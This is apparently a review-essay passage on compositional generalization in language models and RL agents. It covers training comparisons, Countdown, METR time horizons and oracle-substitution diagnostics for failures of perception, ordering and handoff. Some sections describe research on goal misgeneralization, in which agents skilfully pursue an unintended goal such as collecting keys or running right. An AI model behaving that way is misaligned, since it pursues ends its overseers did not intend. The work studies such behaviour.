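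*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the two kinds of training on tasks involving data structures such as lists and search trees. An atomic task requires one operation, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A compound task might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

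Training on atomic tasks, which use a single operation, improved performance on those tasks. It helped only slightly on compound tasks that repeated one operation, and hardly at all on those that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on compound tasks improved performance on them and was about as good as atomic training for single operations. The two kinds of training differed most when the model had to compute several intermediate results separately and then merge them. In that setting, every model was almost perfect on atomic tasks, but the performance of the model with atomic training quickly fell to near zero as compound tasks got longer.

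He and colleagues gave both models the same number of training steps. Each compound problem contained five to ten operations, so the model with compound training got more practice at each operation, which may account for some of its advantage. The extra practice can't explain the results on merging, because the atomic skills there were already close to perfect. He and colleagues offer two explanations, that errors accumulate over a chain and that earlier steps create situations that practice on single operations doesn't cover.

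Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* that a model has to learn both skills and routing. Skills are local operations, such as substituting one expression into another. Routing determines which earlier result each operation uses. For instance, someone who has derived x = 2y + 1 from one equation must know to use it in the second equation, and practising substitution alone doesn't teach this.

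Kong and colleagues tested the idea on string functions like the ones Yuan and colleagues used. They trained a model on chains of three functions and tested it on longer or new chains. RL on chains taught individual functions as effectively as direct training on them, and it also generalised to new chains. When the researchers left one function out of RL, extra practice on that function alone didn't make up for the loss in performance, because the model needed to practise chains that included it.

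Models don't always need such practice. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote programs that simulate moving objects. After RL, it passed every check on 60–70% of tasks with unseen combinations, such as a moving box with gravity, up from almost none. The paper suggests that these combinations were easier because the model could merge pieces of code without inventing a new approach. In maths problems, by contrast, a model may have to change two familiar methods to make them work together.

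### What should come first?

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) seems to recommend the opposite of compound training. Cheng and colleagues invented thousands of biographies and taught a model two skills: recalling facts from training and using facts in the prompt. A question that combines the two might ask what a company's new chief editor's business partner does for a living. The prompt identifies the editor, and the model has to recall who the partner is and what the partner's occupation is.

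A model trained only on the separate skills correctly answered 35% of combined questions of a familiar form, and 28% when familiar relations, such as "business partner" and "occupation", occurred in a new sequence. A model trained directly on combined questions scored 90% on the familiar forms and 76% on the new sequences. Its score fell to 18% when a question included a relation absent from all the training questions, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that it had memorised patterns. But the new sequences are a strict test of recombination, and 76% is quite good. The 18% also reflects the difficulty of using an untrained relation.

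RL on combined questions then greatly improved the model that had learned both skills separately, but barely helped the one that had started with combined questions. Models that had learned only one skill didn't generalise well. So learning the skills separately helped, but the successful model still practised combining them during RL.

Kong and colleagues, however, found that models generalised better after supervised training on chains than on isolated functions. The disagreement may be partly due to how the two groups divided their training data. Cheng and colleagues split one pool of combined questions between supervised training and RL, so a model that began with combined questions had less to gain from seeing more. Kong and colleagues found that RL worked best on combinations that supervised training had left out.

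### Does reinforcement learning create the ability?

Some researchers think RL only amplifies what a model can already do. Their main evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. An RL-trained model usually scores higher when each model gets one attempt, but the original model often catches up when both get hundreds. The original model could therefore already produce the correct answers, but it did so rarely.

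Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern on one and two functions but not on longer chains. On chains of five functions, the lead of the model trained on both single functions and pairs grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) removed the uncertainty about pretraining by training a network from scratch on known chains of symbol replacements. After RL, the network solved held-out problems that the pretrained network rarely solved even with many more attempts.

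RL that rewards only correct answers still needs an occasional success to reinforce. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows how much these occasional successes matter. Its task uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. For example, applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and then applying G gives 12134. The test problems combine two to four operations.

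Qu trained three small models until they performed F and G separately with near-perfect accuracy. None solved any of the 150 test combinations in 64 attempts each. Some copies of the models then received 100 or 300 worked examples of combinations before RL. The table shows accuracy on a single attempt before and after RL.

| Worked combinations before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
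|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Qu found that, before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries. These few successes seem to have been enough for it to start improving without examples, so the ability may not have been entirely new.

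This helps explain results that otherwise conflict. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on problems with three to five parts brought no improvement unless earlier supervised training had included two-part problems. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results, but their model practised on pairs, many of which it could already solve given enough attempts. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) started RL on chains of four string functions, where successes were rare, and accuracy stayed below 3%. A short period of supervised training on combinations raised accuracy to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%.

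Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, go further and conclude that supervised training gives a model the ability to combine steps, while RL only maintains it. In their experiments, a handful of examples that a model couldn't solve by a shortcut worked better than ten times as many that it could. They found that RL did not extend the ability to deeper combinations, but Yuan and colleagues found that it did. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar result to Yuan's for problems joined so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. Adding chains of two problems to RL raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one.

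When RL turns a handful of successes in 128,000 attempts into success about half the time, whether it "created" the ability is partly a question of wording. The more useful result for recombination tests is that a model can perform every part of a task perfectly and still never complete the whole task.

The reverse can happen too. Qu trained other copies of the models on F alone and then on 300 combinations, so these copies saw G only inside chains. They solved some complete problems but got G wrong almost every time when tested on it separately. A calibrated baseline would have predicted that they would solve none, because the separate test did not detect a skill they could use inside chains.

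### Countdown, where nobody states the order

In the number game Countdown, the player must combine given numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target, using each number once. With 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. The operations are easy, but the player has to find which ones to use and in what order, which makes Countdown an unstated-order test.

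Yuan and colleagues tested whether practice with nested functions helped a model play Countdown. They first taught the model the basics of both tasks, after which it solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. After RL on string functions, including nested pairs, it solved 35%, although it had received no RL on Countdown. Practice on single string functions raised the score only to about 20%. The string problems don't require a search for the right order, so the model may have transferred a general ability to carry several steps through to the end. Accuracy on puzzles with four numbers was only about 6%.

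Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the game in more detail. They trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters by RL on puzzles with three or four numbers. Within 32 attempts, the models solved 68% to 75% of new puzzles with five numbers and 41% to 45% of those with six.

The number of possibilities grows quickly as numbers are added. Three different numbers allow 3! × 4² × 2 = 192 ways to choose an order, two operations and the placement of brackets. Four numbers allow 7,680, five about 430,000 and six about 31 million. Many of these are equivalent, and a puzzle may have several solutions, but a model can't try them all in one answer. It could still search a small part of them by writing out promising expressions and rejecting those that miss the target, or it could use a rule of thumb, such as multiplying to get close and then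 adjusting, and its success rate doesn't show which it does.

Park and colleagues also kept the number of inputs the same while holding out every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C, along with its four-number extensions such as A/B + C + D. The smallest model still learned to produce these patterns, first the short one and then the longer ones.

The patterns were absent only from RL, since any language model has seen arithmetic of this kind. Park and colleagues checked the original model and found that it could write all the held-out patterns. But it very rarely used them on the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training. It did not know when to use each pattern, and it learned this from puzzles with other solutions.

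The shape of a solution also affected how reliably the models produced it. The table below gives the share of a model's answers of each shape that were correct, for four-number solutions whose final operation is division.

| Shape of the solution | Example | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers on each side | (A + B) ÷ (C − D) | 88% | 91% |
| Three numbers, then one | (A × B − C) ÷ D | 77% | 83% |
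| One number, then three | A ÷ (B − C/D) | 61% | 80% |

Park and colleagues attribute the last row to what they call a lookahead bottleneck. A language model writes from left to right, so it has to commit to "A ÷" before it has written the expression that makes this a good choice. If it had already worked out B − C/D in its notes, the order of writing should matter much less. The weakness therefore suggests that the smallest model often failed to work out the later part in advance. Models that learned from worked solutions did not have this weakness, so the puzzle does not make it unavoidable.

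### Learning the skills from the prompt

A model can also learn a skill from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used symbols with invented meanings to test whether models could combine skills learned this way. In one task, an asterisk before two words means "replace each with its opposite", and a hash sign after them means "swap them". With both symbols, "Rich Humble" becomes "Proud Poor".

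The prompts contained examples of each operation and usually a few of both together. More examples of the combination helped, but more examples of the separate operations made most of the 12 models worse. Llama-13B lost an average of 7.5 percentage points when the number of examples per operation rose from 2 to 30. The models often performed only one of the two operations, and they made this mistake more often when the prompt included more examples of that operation.

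The models in this experiment could find opposites and swap words, but they seem to have matched the new problem to whichever examples shared a symbol with it. Showing intermediate steps in the combined examples didn't reliably help, because the models could still match a simple example to the wrong step. The researchers got better results by rewriting each simple example as a combined one with a step marked as missing, which showed where the skill belonged. Most of these models are now several generations old, and newer ones may not need this help.

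### Reading an image and reasoning about it

Ontalvilla and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when it has to combine a visual skill with a verbal one on its own. In one task, they turned ordinary written questions into images. They either asked the model for the answer directly or used two calls, one to transcribe the question and one to answer the transcribed question. They call the difference between the two scores the skill composition gap. A third condition gave the model the original text, an oracle substitution for reading. The table gives average accuracy across five sets of questions.

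| Model | Direct answer | Two separate calls | Original text supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6-Vicuna-13B | 18.9% | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 55.4% | 74.5% | 77.0% |
| Molmo-72B | 75.4% | 80.9% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 89.5% | 89.8% | 91.5% |

Splitting the job into reading and answering raised Llama's score by 19 points, while replacing its transcription with the correct text added only 2.5 more. Llama could read the questions and answer them, but it often failed to do both in one step. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored almost the same whether or not the job was split. It may be better at combining skills, or it may have been trained on this combination, since its training data included invoices, forms and other documents.

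A small gap can also mean that a model lacks one of the skills. In a second task, the models counted objects in photographs. The two-call version asked them to list the objects' positions in one call and count the list in the next. Molmo-7B got 57% right when it answered directly but only 16% with two calls. When the researchers gave it accurate lists, it counted 38% of them correctly. Because the two-call method worked worse than the model's usual one, the comparison is weak evidence of how well the model combines skills.

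### Agents that work for a day or more

Most of these experiments used models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and current agents are far more capable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour.

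To do this, an agent has to read unfamiliar code, find the cause of a problem, change several files and correct its own mistakes. The right sequence depends on the project, so the agent can't just replay a stored routine. A 27-hour task made up of five-minute steps would have 324 of them. An agent that could never recover from an error would need to get each step right 99.8% of the time to finish half of its attempts. Real agents notice and fix errors, so their individual steps can be less reliable, but they must still join hundreds of familiar steps in sequences they have not seen as a whole.

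The 27-hour figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put this one between about 12 and 62 hours. The estimated rate of improvement was much more stable. Even 12 hours of work would require a lot of recombination.

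Time horizons don't measure recombination on its own, though. A longer task doesn't necessarily combine skills in a newer way, and it isn't necessarily harder. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. METR also doesn't hold out particular combinations of skills, and outsiders don't know which combinations the developers used in training. A project may be new as a whole even though each short sequence of steps in it is familiar. Without separate scores for the component skills, there is no calibrated baseline for the result.

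Developers also train these agents extensively on complete software tasks, so the agents practise combining skills, which the small models often did not. The failures of a model that has practised only single functions therefore don't reliably predict what such an agent can do.

Feedback makes it even harder to infer planning from long tasks. In software, an agent can run its code after every change and use the result to choose its next step. As in automatic chaining, each correction can expose the next error to fix, so an agent can make a lot of progress without comparing plans. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes weaker results where success depends on judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

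## How can a failure of search be told from a failure of perception or representation?

An agent that doesn't open a red door may have found no plan, mistaken a glass chest for a wall, or found the right plan and dropped the key. The score is the same in each case. To narrow down the cause, researchers can measure how often the agent completes each subgoal alone and use those rates to calculate how often it should complete the whole chain. They can then do one part of the agent's job for it and see whether the score recovers.

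### Seven suspects

| Suspect | What an observer typically sees | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Not seeing the object | The agent wanders past it, and also fails the single subgoal in the same scene | A correct list of the objects and their positions |
| Wrong binding | It goes straight to an object that shares one property with the target, such as a red ball instead of a red key | Marking the target |
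| Misreading the instruction | It completes a familiar task instead, or behaves the same when the instruction changes | Wording that it follows reliably |
| Not finding the order | It performs each step well but takes one that leads nowhere | Stating the order |
| Bad handoff | It completes one subgoal, then fails the next from where it ended up | A familiar starting position for each skill |
| Errors piling up | It can fail at any point, and fails more often on longer chains | Correcting each error before the next step |
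| A different goal | It acts skilfully and consistently to reach something else | Training in which the two goals conflict |

The signs of a search failure overlap with those of a perception or representation failure. For example, Box-World's original control agent may have failed to look ahead, or it may have failed to match distant keys with their locks. Attention weights like those researchers examined in gSCAN can't show by themselves which kind of failure occurred.

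### Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent with the wrong goal is easy to mistake for a bad planner. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key, and the agent earned reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes reversed this ratio. There, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had probably learned to collect keys for their own sake, which works well when keys are scarce, but its behavior looked like a poor ordering of subgoals.

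Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but behaves as if it were maximising a different reward. Their formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that the agent produced. One treats it as the work of an agent pursuing some reward R, and the other as the output of a "device", a fixed policy d with no goal:

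p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d)

The sums run over all candidate rewards and all candidate devices, and η is the weight each one gets in advance. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the test but p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ) on average. In a small gridworld, the probability of being an agent was 99.99% for a policy that always walked to the goal's old location and 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

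A simpler check is to run levels where the order of subgoals is trivial but the tempting object is present. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model, to navigate grids described in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. The model could fetch the key before going to the door when it needed to, so an inability to find the order doesn't explain these detours.

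More varied training can also reveal or remove the problem. In CoinRun, a platform game where the coin was normally at the right end of the level, agents learned to run right and ignore coins placed elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result worked better than training on random ones, though it didn't always succeed.

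### What the separate scores predict

Suppose an agent has to fetch a key, take another key out of a locked chest and open a locked door. Researchers first test each subgoal alone, in scenes as cluttered as those in the full test. The agent succeeds 95% of the time with the loose key, 90% with the chest and 80% with the door. If these successes are independent, the calibrated baseline for the chain is

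0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684

They may not be independent, since a badly lit room could make all three subgoals harder. But there are limits to how much this can matter. The separate failure rates are 5%, 10% and 20%. If no two failures ever fall in the same attempt, 35% of attempts contain a failure and 65% succeed. If the failures overlap as much as possible, 80% succeed, which is the rate for the door alone. For n subgoals with success rates p₁ to pₙ, the general rule is

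max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The agent completes the chain 30% of the time, but no dependence between the subgoals could lower the score below 65%. So either the agent is attempting the wrong chain, or it performs at least one subgoal worse within the chain than alone.

The rule is less useful for long chains. If an agent succeeds at each of ten subgoals 90% of the time, its success rate on the whole chain could be anywhere from 0% to 90%, with 35% expected if the subgoals are independent. A score of 10% would be suspicious but not conclusive.

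### Supplying one answer at a time

The researchers then repeat the full test on the same levels, making one oracle substitution at a time. To test perception, they replace the camera image with a list of every object and its colour and position. To test ordering, they tell the agent to take the blue key, open the chest, take the red key and open the red door. To test handoffs, they move the agent to a familiar starting position after each completed subgoal and let it keep whatever it is carrying.

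Each substitution can give away more than intended. If the researchers put the agent next to the chest, they also tell it where to go next, so a neutral spot in the middle of the room is better. A list of only the useful objects reveals which ones matter.

In the example, success rises from 30% to 32% when the agent receives the order, and to 66% when it gets clean starts. With 100 attempts per condition, the two-point difference could easily be chance, but the 36-point difference is too large for that. The problem is therefore in the handoffs. With clean starts, the agent still had to choose the order itself, and it succeeded almost as often as its separate skills predict. So it must have found the right order nearly every time, whether by searching or by following a rule.

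The table shows this pattern beside those that would point to ordering or perception. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| What the researchers supply | Handoff at fault | Ordering at fault | Perception at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| A correct list of objects | 31% | 33% | 67% |
| The correct order | 32% | 67% | 34% |
| Clean starts | 66% | 31% | 30% |

A failure of search would produce the ordering pattern, but so would missing knowledge, such as never having learned that chests can contain keys. The researchers can separate these explanations by telling the agent the relevant facts, such as "the red key is in the blue chest", but not the order of the subgoals. If this restores the score, the agent could work out the order and lacked only the facts. If the agent still fails unless it is also told the order, a failure of search is much more likely.

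If the results show the perception pattern, the difficulty must come from something that occurs only in the chain, such as having to recognise a key through glass, because the agent did well on the separate subgoals in similar scenes. Giving the agent a correct list of objects may also raise its scores on the separate subgoals, in which case the researchers need to recalculate the baseline.

These tests also face practical obstacles. A network trained on images usually can't take a list of objects as input, so researchers have to train a second agent on such lists and compare the two. Clean starts require a simulator that can reset the agent in the middle of a task, which wasn't possible in the BEHAVIOR-1K study of household robots.

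### When two parts fail together

Testing one substitution at a time can miss a fault. Suppose the agent gets ordering and handoffs right on 66% of levels each, independently. The expected score is 0.684 × 0.66 × 0.66, or about 30%. Supplying either the correct ordering or the correct handoffs raises it to 45%, and supplying both raises it to 68%, so each fault is visible in this case.

Suppose instead that the choice of order and the handoff both fail on the same 56% of levels, perhaps because those levels have the most crowded rooms. The score is again about 30% (0.684 × 0.44). Neither substitution helps alone on these levels, because an agent given the order still fails at the handoff, and an agent given a clean start still chooses the wrong order. A researcher who tried only one substitution at a time would wrongly conclude that neither problem was present. Testing every combination avoids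 this mistake, but three substitutions require eight conditions, including the one with no help. A check that needs fewer conditions is to supply every kind of help and then withdraw one at a time.

Engineers face the same problem in systems built from several learned parts. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied a program that wrote captions for photographs. One part listed the objects it detected, another wrote possible captions from the list, and a third chose the best caption. The researchers paid people online to correct the output of one part, then ran the rest of the program on the corrected version. The designers had expected object detection to matter most, but the gain was 27% from correcting the choice of caption, 18% from correcting detection and 3% from correcting caption writing.

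A correction could make the result worse. For one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the program wrongly detected a computer. After people corrected its list of objects, the caption described a person, because the caption-writing part treated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely. A substitution that lowers the score therefore doesn't show that the original part was working well.

### Alchemy and its hidden rules

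*Alchemy*, the benchmark in Wang, King and colleagues (2021), provides a real example of two interacting faults. In this 3D game, the player dips stones in potions to make them more valuable, then drops them into a cauldron for points. Hidden rules, called the chemistry, determine what each potion does. The chemistry stays the same for ten trials and then changes, so a good player experiments early and uses the results later.

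A program that tracked which chemistries were still possible and searched over its available moves averaged 284 points. A program that dipped stones at random until they reached their maximum value averaged 146, and a powerful trained agent averaged only 156.

The agent might have struggled with the images or with the many small movements the game requires. To check, the researchers built a symbolic version that lists the features of every stone and potion and lets the player combine any two in one step. An agent trained on this version scored 155, so these difficulties alone could not explain the low score. When the researchers also gave the agent the current chemistry, it scored almost as well as the searching program, so it could choose a good sequence of potions once it knew what they did. Without this help, the agent's moves usually revealed the chemistry, but it didn't use the information.

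In 3D, by contrast, supplying the chemistry helped somewhat, and adding the symbolic descriptions without the chemistry didn't help at all. Supplying both brought the agent close to the best possible score. Perception was therefore a serious problem, but it showed only when the agent had rules to apply to what it saw. Testing the symbolic descriptions alone would not have revealed it.

In a further experiment, the researchers also had the agent predict, during training, how many stones and potions of each kind were present. In the symbolic version, this alone raised its score close to the best possible, with no help during the test. So the agent had failed to work out the rules at least partly because of how it had learned to represent the scene. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later reported significant improvements on the symbolic version from an agent that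 used a model of the game to plan as it played. Since better representation and added planning can both help on the same task, we can't tell which one an agent lacked just from finding that one of them helped.

### Separating seeing from planning

With a model that accepts both images and text, it is easy to replace an image of a scene with a written description. *Learning Visual Spatial Planning from Symbolic State via Modality-Gap-Aware Self-Distillation* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model of this kind, on three sorts of grid puzzle. In one of them, the model had to plan a route to a printer, pick it up and carry it to a table. The model solved 11.2% of the puzzles from images and 36.9% from exact written descriptions. Poor perception therefore lowered its score by about 26 percentage points, but it still failed most of the puzzles even with an exact description.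 Larger models do much better, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 67% from images.

Luo and colleagues then trained the small model to answer questions about what was in the images. Its score for recovering the scene rose from 29.2% to 43.1%, but its planning score on correct descriptions fell from 35.2% to 24.3%. Overall success from images still rose, from 11.2% to 17.7%, so the decline in planning would not have been visible from that number alone. In a second stage of training, a copy of the model that could read the written description guided the one that saw only images. This restored the planning score and kept most of the gain in perception.

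Researchers can also keep a model's perception and replace its planning. In *SYMBOLIZER* (2026), a vision-language model describes the scene in symbols and an ordinary search algorithm finds the plan. This worked far better than having such models plan directly. The descriptions must have been good enough to support a plan, so poor vision can't explain most of the difference. But a model that writes a plan directly must also predict the result of every action, so the gain could come from more reliable prediction as well as from better search.

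Some studies supply nothing and instead record whether the model described the scene correctly and whether it then succeeded. This is much weaker evidence. In *VLAN* (2026), a navigation benchmark, naming the obstacle correctly seems to have had little to do with whether Llama 3.2 11B got past it. The model named the wrong kind of obstacle and failed to navigate in 58.7% of cases, named it wrongly but succeeded in 20.1%, named it correctly but failed in 16.7%, and got both right in 4.5%. It therefore succeeded in 21% of the cases where it named the obstacle correctly and 26% of those where it didn't. Taken alone, the 58.7% figure would seem to point to a failure of perception.

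Sorting errors by reading a model's written reasoning has a different weakness. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, studied visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples, and traced about 80% of failures to perception. But they assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong. A model that misread a shape might also have missed the rule, so correcting its perception wouldn't necessarily fix all of those failures. More convincingly, they improved results by having a model describe each image separately before it tried to solve the puzzle, so the descriptions couldn't reveal the pattern that connected the images.

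To estimate how GPT-OSS-20B represents a grid, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. They then checked the model's moves against the reconstruction. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. An agent that makes such a move may be choosing sensibly from an inaccurate representation of the grid.

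This figure probably overstates how many errors a bad map explains. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so a random mistake will sometimes fit the reconstruction by chance. In mazes with a single route, the figure was only 37.4%. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one (about 87% compared with 82.5%), so the probe can't have captured everything the model used. Altering the activations at single layers where the probe could read the map didn't change the model's choices.

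### The same task from another viewpoint

Representation can matter even if the agent sees every object clearly. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, trained agents to find and lift ten objects but to put only three of them on a bed, then tested them on putting the other seven there. In every version of the task, the agents had the same network design and had to pick up the object before taking it to the bed.

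| What the agent saw | Training | New objects on the bed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole grid from above, in a fixed view | 99% | 40% |
| A 5 × 5 area of the grid centred on the agent | 93% | 60% |
| A 3D room in first person | 99% | 63% |

Centring the view on the agent raised its success with new objects by 20 points, although it made the training task harder. Hill and colleagues suggest that this helps because the agent always occupies the same place in its view. An object one square to the left then looks much the same wherever the agent stands, so what the agent learns about moving towards one object applies more easily to others. In control experiments, restricting the view without keeping the agent in a fixed place did not bring the same benefit.

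The order of the steps was identical in all three versions, so a difference in how the agents searched for that order can't explain the results. A researcher who tested only the fixed view might have wrongly concluded that the agent couldn't combine "lift" and "put" with new objects. The comparison between the two grids is more informative than the comparison with the 3D room, which differed from the grids in many other ways. Each version had only five trained agents.

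Hill and colleagues trained agents to find "a box" or something that is "not a box", then tested "not" with objects for which the agents had learned only the positive instruction. When training had used "not" with six objects, the agents succeeded 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two objects in the room. Success rose to 60% with 40 objects and 78% with 100. With few examples, the agents may have learned "not a box" as a name for the other objects in that training set. If so, they failed because they misread the instruction, not because they planned badly.

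### Carrying out a plan that someone else wrote

To test execution alone, researchers can supply both the plan and all the knowledge it requires. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model didn't have to decide what to do next, so no failure could be due to search.

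For t independent steps of accuracy p, the calibrated baseline is pᵗ, so the number of steps a model can complete without a mistake with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9%, the number rises to about 693, so a small improvement in accuracy lets the model complete much longer tasks.

Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main experiment, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of still having a correct total fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce this result, but the error rate rose as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues found one reason, which they call self-conditioning, by rewriting the record of earlier turns. When this record contained more wrong answers, the model made more mistakes at turn 100, even though the researchers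 scored only whether it correctly updated the total from the previous turn. With a completely correct record, models of more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100. Correcting the record serves the same purpose here as giving a robot a clean start.

Models trained to reason before answering did not have this weakness. A separate test measured how many steps a model could carry out in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Models that had to answer without working through the steps managed at most six.

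These results show that pᵗ can be too high a baseline for recombination tests. If errors make later errors more likely, a long chain will score below pᵗ even when the agent has the correct plan. Sinha and colleagues argue that this explains some well-known failures on long puzzles, where models followed a correct plan for many steps before going wrong. However, their task is much simpler than most agent tasks. It has only one correct sequence, and a model that acts in the world can often detect and undo a mistake.

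### Measuring ability that goes unused

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use a calibrated baseline for a different purpose. They want to know whether a model makes full use of its abilities when it pursues a goal. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀])

where E[R_π] is the model's average result, E[R_π₀] is the average result of acting at random, and max E[R_π*] is the best average result that its abilities allow. A model that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if it is bad at the task. A model that does no better than chance scores 0.

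In the simplest task, the model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. Suppose random pairs make towers of 15 cm on average, the model should be able to reach 17 cm given how well it measures, and it actually builds towers of 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

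To find out how well the model could do with the abilities it has, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to estimate the height of a block. They then simulated thousands of towers, using a program that added errors like the model's to each block's height and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height. The separate abilities in these tasks were thinking of possible arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best one and building it. In some versions, the environment replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

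Most of the eight models, all now several generations old, fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without doing so. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement but no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. Encouraging prompts helped somewhat, and longer inputs did not explain the shortfall.

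Everitt and colleagues warn that the measure is valid only if the model understands how the subtasks fit together. Otherwise, a low score may reflect poor planning instead of a failure to apply its abilities. They read the models' written reasoning and found that nearly all of it took the right approach, although some models needed a hint in the two-tower tasks that their first idea might not be the best. The measure also assumes that models try harder on short subtasks. If a model made little effort on those too, the measure would underestimate its ability and so overestimate its goal-directedness.

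For example, if random behaviour never opens the door, the agent with the bad handoffs has a goal-directedness of 0.30 / 0.684, or about 0.44. This suggests that the agent wastes more than half of its ability, yet it found the right order and attempted every step. A score below 1 shows that the agent lost performance when it combined its skills, but only further tests can show why.

### Can representation and search be separated?

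All these tests rely on a distinction between representing a situation and searching for a plan, but a good enough representation can make search unnecessary. Suppose each box in Box-World were labeled with the number of steps from there to the gem. An agent could solve any level by opening the available box with the lowest number. A network might compute something like these labels while it processes the image, which would make choosing a box trivial. If that network failed, it would be unclear whether its representation or its search was at fault.

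*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a property called planning invariance. A policy has this property if it acts the same way when its goal is a distant place as when its goal is a waypoint on the route there. Such a policy gains nothing from a planner that supplies waypoints. Under some further assumptions, if it succeeds on short routes, it will also succeed on long ones through the same territory.

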